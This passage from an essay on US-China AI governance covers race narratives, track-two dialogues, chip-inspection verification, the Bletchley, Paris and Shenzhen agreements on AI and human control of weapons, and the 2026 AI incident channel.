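ÓhÉigeartaigh has since replied to the rivalry view. In his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he repeats that American companies are the ones racing and adds that China puts long-term development first.

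Some of those companies have found the story useful. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that his company needed billions of dollars from the government because China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian AI safety bill would let China take the lead. These examples come from an article in Transformer. The article draws on a paper that its writer produced with ÓhÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for ÓhÉigeartaigh's view.

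In the worked example, race talk could do damage by lowering each government's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint, or by persuading both that the payoff from racing alone is 5 when it is really 3. If enough people in Washington believed the talk and acted on it, Beijing would have reason to race too, and the talk would come true. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground, but that anxiety was a reaction to an American product and might have arisen without any talk of a race.

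The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the superpower race is real and barely controlled. He and ÓhÉigeartaigh could both be right if a race that began as a fiction has become real. In that case, correcting the original mistake would not be enough, because Chinese leaders have to plan around the chip controls.

Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders also overestimate the benefit of winning, because racing leaves less time for safety research and a country that built superintelligence first might lose control of it. If so, racing alone could be worth much less than 4, and both sides would do better to hold back. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. If they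 are right about the danger, the important misunderstanding is about AI, and American and Chinese officials could share it even if they understood each other perfectly.

### Translations, workshops and dialogues since 2020

The 2020 paper recommended translation, exchanges and joint meetings, and people have since done much of this. Stanford's DigiChina project and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have published English translations of many Chinese AI policies, so an American official can usually find out what a Chinese regulation requires.

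Better access to Chinese documents has not obviously made US officials more trusting. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces key work on the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Ignorance of Chinese policy is therefore a poor explanation for the controls, though this doesn't show that reading Chinese policy makes people suspicious.

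The Cambridge–Beijing workshops continued for at least three years. Cambridge, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the organisers in December 2021. That workshop's announcement, *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance, named "distrust between cultures" as an obstacle. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng chaired the third workshop a year later, and CSER posted a recording of the panel. The meetings had some value because they kept a group of researchers in touch while relations were bad, but we can't tell from a recorded panel whether anyone's trust increased.

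Track-two dialogues, which bring together scholars, former officials and other unofficial participants from rival countries, have produced more. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of a separate dialogue on AI and national security, in which participants discussed shared concerns about cyber and biological risks. Participants say such talks build understanding and prepare the way for official negotiations.

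ChinaTechNews reports that American officials are sceptical of the talks and allege that China sends spies to them. Even without spies, the participants can't bind their governments. They can correct misunderstandings and draft an agreement. But if the barrier is a commitment problem, someone with authority still has to make cheating unattractive.

Official mistrust does not seem to have fallen. The distillation accusations came in the same month as a planned visit by Xi to the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown that September and also wanted to keep China from buying the best chips. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Around the same time, China's intelligence chief warned that "certain countries"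 could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

Six years of better translations and regular meetings did not produce the trust that the paper's argument might lead us to hope for. It would be unfair to conclude that the 2020 remedies failed, because they were tiny next to the chip controls and nobody knows how bad relations would have been without them.

### Checking instead of trusting

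A government that can't trust a promise may be able to check whether the other side is keeping it. In the version of the example where racing alone pays 5, suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a secret race early enough for the other state to catch up, leaving both with 2. Cheating then pays 3.5 on average, and restraining alone pays 1. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the other state restrains is at least 2/3, the same threshold as at the start. If inspectors catch 80% of cheating, the threshold falls to 2/9. If the chance of detection is below one in three, cheating pays more than restraint even when the other state is certain to restrain.

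For AI, the most promising things to check are large data centres and their specialised chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would test whether the snapshots matched it. The inspectors would also need to know who owned the world's advanced chips, to rule out secret training elsewhere.

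Verifying compliance is difficult when companies smuggle chips. ChinaTechNews reports that in September 2026 Amodei proposed a crackdown on smuggling into China. Rendall and colleagues write that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. If a secret project could gain a decisive lead in a few weeks, inspectors might discover it too late for the other state to respond.

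Inspection can also expose secrets. Fearon notes that before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Japan could not prove its strength by explaining its plans to Russia, because that would have made the plans less likely to work. An American company would similarly worry about Chinese inspectors examining its training runs, especially after the distillation dispute, and Chinese officials might suspect American inspectors of looking for targets. Governments would need inspectors or software that could confirm compliance while revealing little else.

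Because of these difficulties, Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on AI development don't. A country that shares a method for keeping AI under control usually loses little if its rival gives nothing back, and it benefits if the rival uses the method. But some safety methods also make models more capable, and governments would still have reason to keep those secret.

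## What governments have agreed without sharing values

Rival governments have signed several agreements on AI since 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in a 2020 paper, where they argued that countries can cooperate without agreeing about everything, and can often accept the same rule while disagreeing about why it is right. This is the paper's second argument, and it could hold even if they were wrong about misunderstanding.

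Some matters need no common rule. Societies weigh the trade-offs in health care differently, for example, so each could regulate medical AI in its own way. The authors think international agreement matters more when one region uses AI built in another, or when military systems react faster than people can judge what is happening.

### The same rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on norms that each party supports for its own reasons. He applied it to citizens of a single country who follow different religions and philosophies, and other writers later extended it to agreement between cultures. The 2020 paper takes an example from Charles Taylor, who argued that Western philosophers and Buddhists can support the same human rights even though they disagree about how special humans are in the cosmos.

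The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a more modest kind of agreement, which he calls "incompletely theorized." People agree on a particular case or rule without settling the theory behind it. Two judges may both rule for a tenant, one to protect the weaker party and the other because of the wording of the lease, without debating what law is for. Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "equality" but disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

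Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms reached in this way risk becoming too thin to have any moral content. Suppose two governments agree that AI weapons must stay under human control. If one means that an officer approves every strike and the other means that an officer switched the system on that morning, they agree on the wording but little else. Johnny Søraker had acknowledged a similar worry in 2006, that such agreements may be fragile.

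ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues draw on Søraker's own answer to reply that a norm is more robust when several philosophies support it. They share Wong's concern about agreements with little moral content, and they don't want one culture to use pragmatic arguments to force its values on another.

This reply describes a good agreement but doesn't show that governments can reach one. The paper also cites the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty as an agreement that countries reached without a common ethics. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it despite their different values. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined, so it does not bind the countries whose weapons it would ban.

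Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. So it makes sense to ask whether an AI agreement stops a signatory from doing something it wanted to do, and whether the agreement would survive a change of leaders or interests.

### Bletchley, New York and Paris

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", promised to study the risks together, and accepted that their policies might differ. No government at the summit publicly refused to sign.

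The next day a smaller group, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, agreed with leading companies on plans for testing new models. China did not take part. The British government had said that some sessions for like-minded countries might not be suitable for China.

The declaration required almost nothing of its signatories, so their signatures are little evidence about any of the barriers. China's absence on the second day is more informative, but "like-minded" is ambiguous. British officials may have objected to Chinese values, or they may not have trusted China with details of how to test for dangerous capabilities. The declaration did have some practical effect. China was among about 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

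In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. American diplomats led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI and respect for human rights. Chinese diplomats led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build up their own AI. The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

That looks like an overlapping consensus, but the Chinese resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against American chip controls. The United States supported the resolution and kept the controls, which it could do because the resolutions are not binding. Wong's objection seems right here. Both governments may sincerely want safer AI and more of it in poor countries, but they could say so without giving anything up.

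The Paris summit of February 2025 is a better test, because the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. About 60 countries, including China, France, India and Japan, signed the statement, which favoured AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. This is close to Wong's complaint. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that American AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that other countries should be wary of technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

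China was on the same side as France and Japan, so the division was not between East and West. Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation, since both governments that refused had seen the text and Britain could say what was missing. Vance's speech combined a value disagreement, over how much governments should regulate, with rivalry over whose technology the world will use.

But rivalry alone does not explain the American refusal. The United States was already restricting chip exports to China when it signed at Bletchley 15 months earlier. The main change between the two summits was the president, though the Paris statement also gave more space to inclusion and the environment, which the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome.

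### Human control of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

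The two governments shared a reason to agree to this, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. Neither has much to gain by breaking the statement, so it may well last, but for the same reason it doesn't show that they could agree on something harder. The statement also leaves open how far AI may help to detect an attack or recommend a response. A president with five minutes to accept or reject an AI's recommendation would still formally be in control.

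Autonomous weapons are harder to agree on because they could give an army an advantage. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules. They did not commit to a binding treaty, and the United States and Russia have opposed binding rules.

The great powers have been reluctant for years to ban fully autonomous weapons. In 2018, according to sources that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite, 28 countries supported a ban, while the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed one. China supported a ban on using the weapons on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them. The United States and Russia disagree about a great deal, but both have large armed forces that might benefit from these weapons.

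The 2020 paper itself describes something close to a commitment problem. Each country may gain a military advantage from such systems, but without an agreement their overall effect may be destabilising. Rivalry explains this case better than misunderstanding or differences in values. The decision to start drafting is only weak evidence that the rivalry has eased, because the conference works by consensus, so any government can still block the result.

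### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to chip controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

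Talks restarted after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump sounded less sure. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to introduce them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had a narrower purpose, to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, which is a danger on which the two governments are not rivals.

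On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the American side excluded chip export controls, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese negotiator described the talks as "not bad".

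When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with an exchange planned for November. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

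The two governments announced the dialogue under different names, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House also said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference in names is harmless as long as officials on both sides mean the same technology, and it fits Sunstein's point that people can agree on a practical matter without agreeing on the concepts behind it.

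Their larger aims differed more. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 10 November Bessent described a dialogue that would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent seems to have been thinking more of an accident that looks like an attack than of false beliefs about Chinese culture, though his phrase could have come from the 2020 paper.

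The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that technical-level conversations had taken place but that he had nothing to announce. He added that each country will always act in its own interests, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

### What Shenzhen settled

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

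BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but does not list any. A report from a financial news site is weak evidence for such an agreement, and "minimum guardrails" could mean almost anything from a promise to keep talking to a shared safety test.

Bessent was more specific the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke of "major" military actions. A drone that picks out a truck and fires at it would fall under the first rule but probably not the second. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)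 reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding therefore looks like the reverse case that Sunstein described, since the governments have agreed on an abstract phrase but not yet on what it covers. Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right if it covers only the decision to start a war. Competition would matter a great deal if it also covered drones and missile defence, where waiting for human approval could mean losing a battle.

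Trump rejected broader rules at the same summit, but reports differ on his wording. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "any form of robust regulation". "Globalist" would mean he was objecting to rules from international bodies, whereas "robust" would mean he was objecting to strict rules from anyone, a disagreement about the role of government that would exist without China. He has also warned repeatedly that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, so rivalry explains at least part of his opposition, though we can't tell how much.

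Xi called for the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has long wanted the UN to play the central role in AI governance. This preference may be sincere, but a country that is behind could also benefit from rules that slow down the leader, and China risks little by supporting global rules that Washington is likely to refuse. China's willingness to accept limits would be easier to judge if the United States accepted a rule that limited both countries' models.

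### Who answers the call

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. Xiao warned that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack, and both countries would benefit from avoiding that mistake, whatever they think of each other's values. Mistrust is the main barrier here, and a channel can help even if much of the mistrust remains.

But the two governments have not publicly defined which incidents should trigger an alert. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests alerts for a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a leading model by a non-state group, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. A government might report such an attack quickly to show that it was not responsible. It would find the theft more embarrassing to report, and it would have a strong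 reason to keep quiet about a malfunctioning system if the system belonged to its own spies.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends shared definitions, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. The review seems especially important, because without it a government could send late or misleading alerts and face few consequences.

Who will staff the channel is also unclear. Officials from the White House National Security Council, the State Department and China's foreign ministry held the 2024 talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that arrangement collapsed after the change of American president mainly because of how it was staffed. Trade officials led the New York talks in 2026, and China's commerce ministry counted the talks as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations,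 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but in an emergency each side would need someone who could quickly judge whether an AI system had malfunctioned.

Some researchers would keep the agenda narrow for now. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers specific projects, such as exchanges on safety testing and exercises in responding to AI risks. Researchers at Brookings think the two countries could discuss red lines only after smaller steps have restored a minimum of trust. Starting small makes sense if mistrust is the barrier, but it is less likely to help with chips, which Washington restricted further the same week the leaders met.

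The new arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
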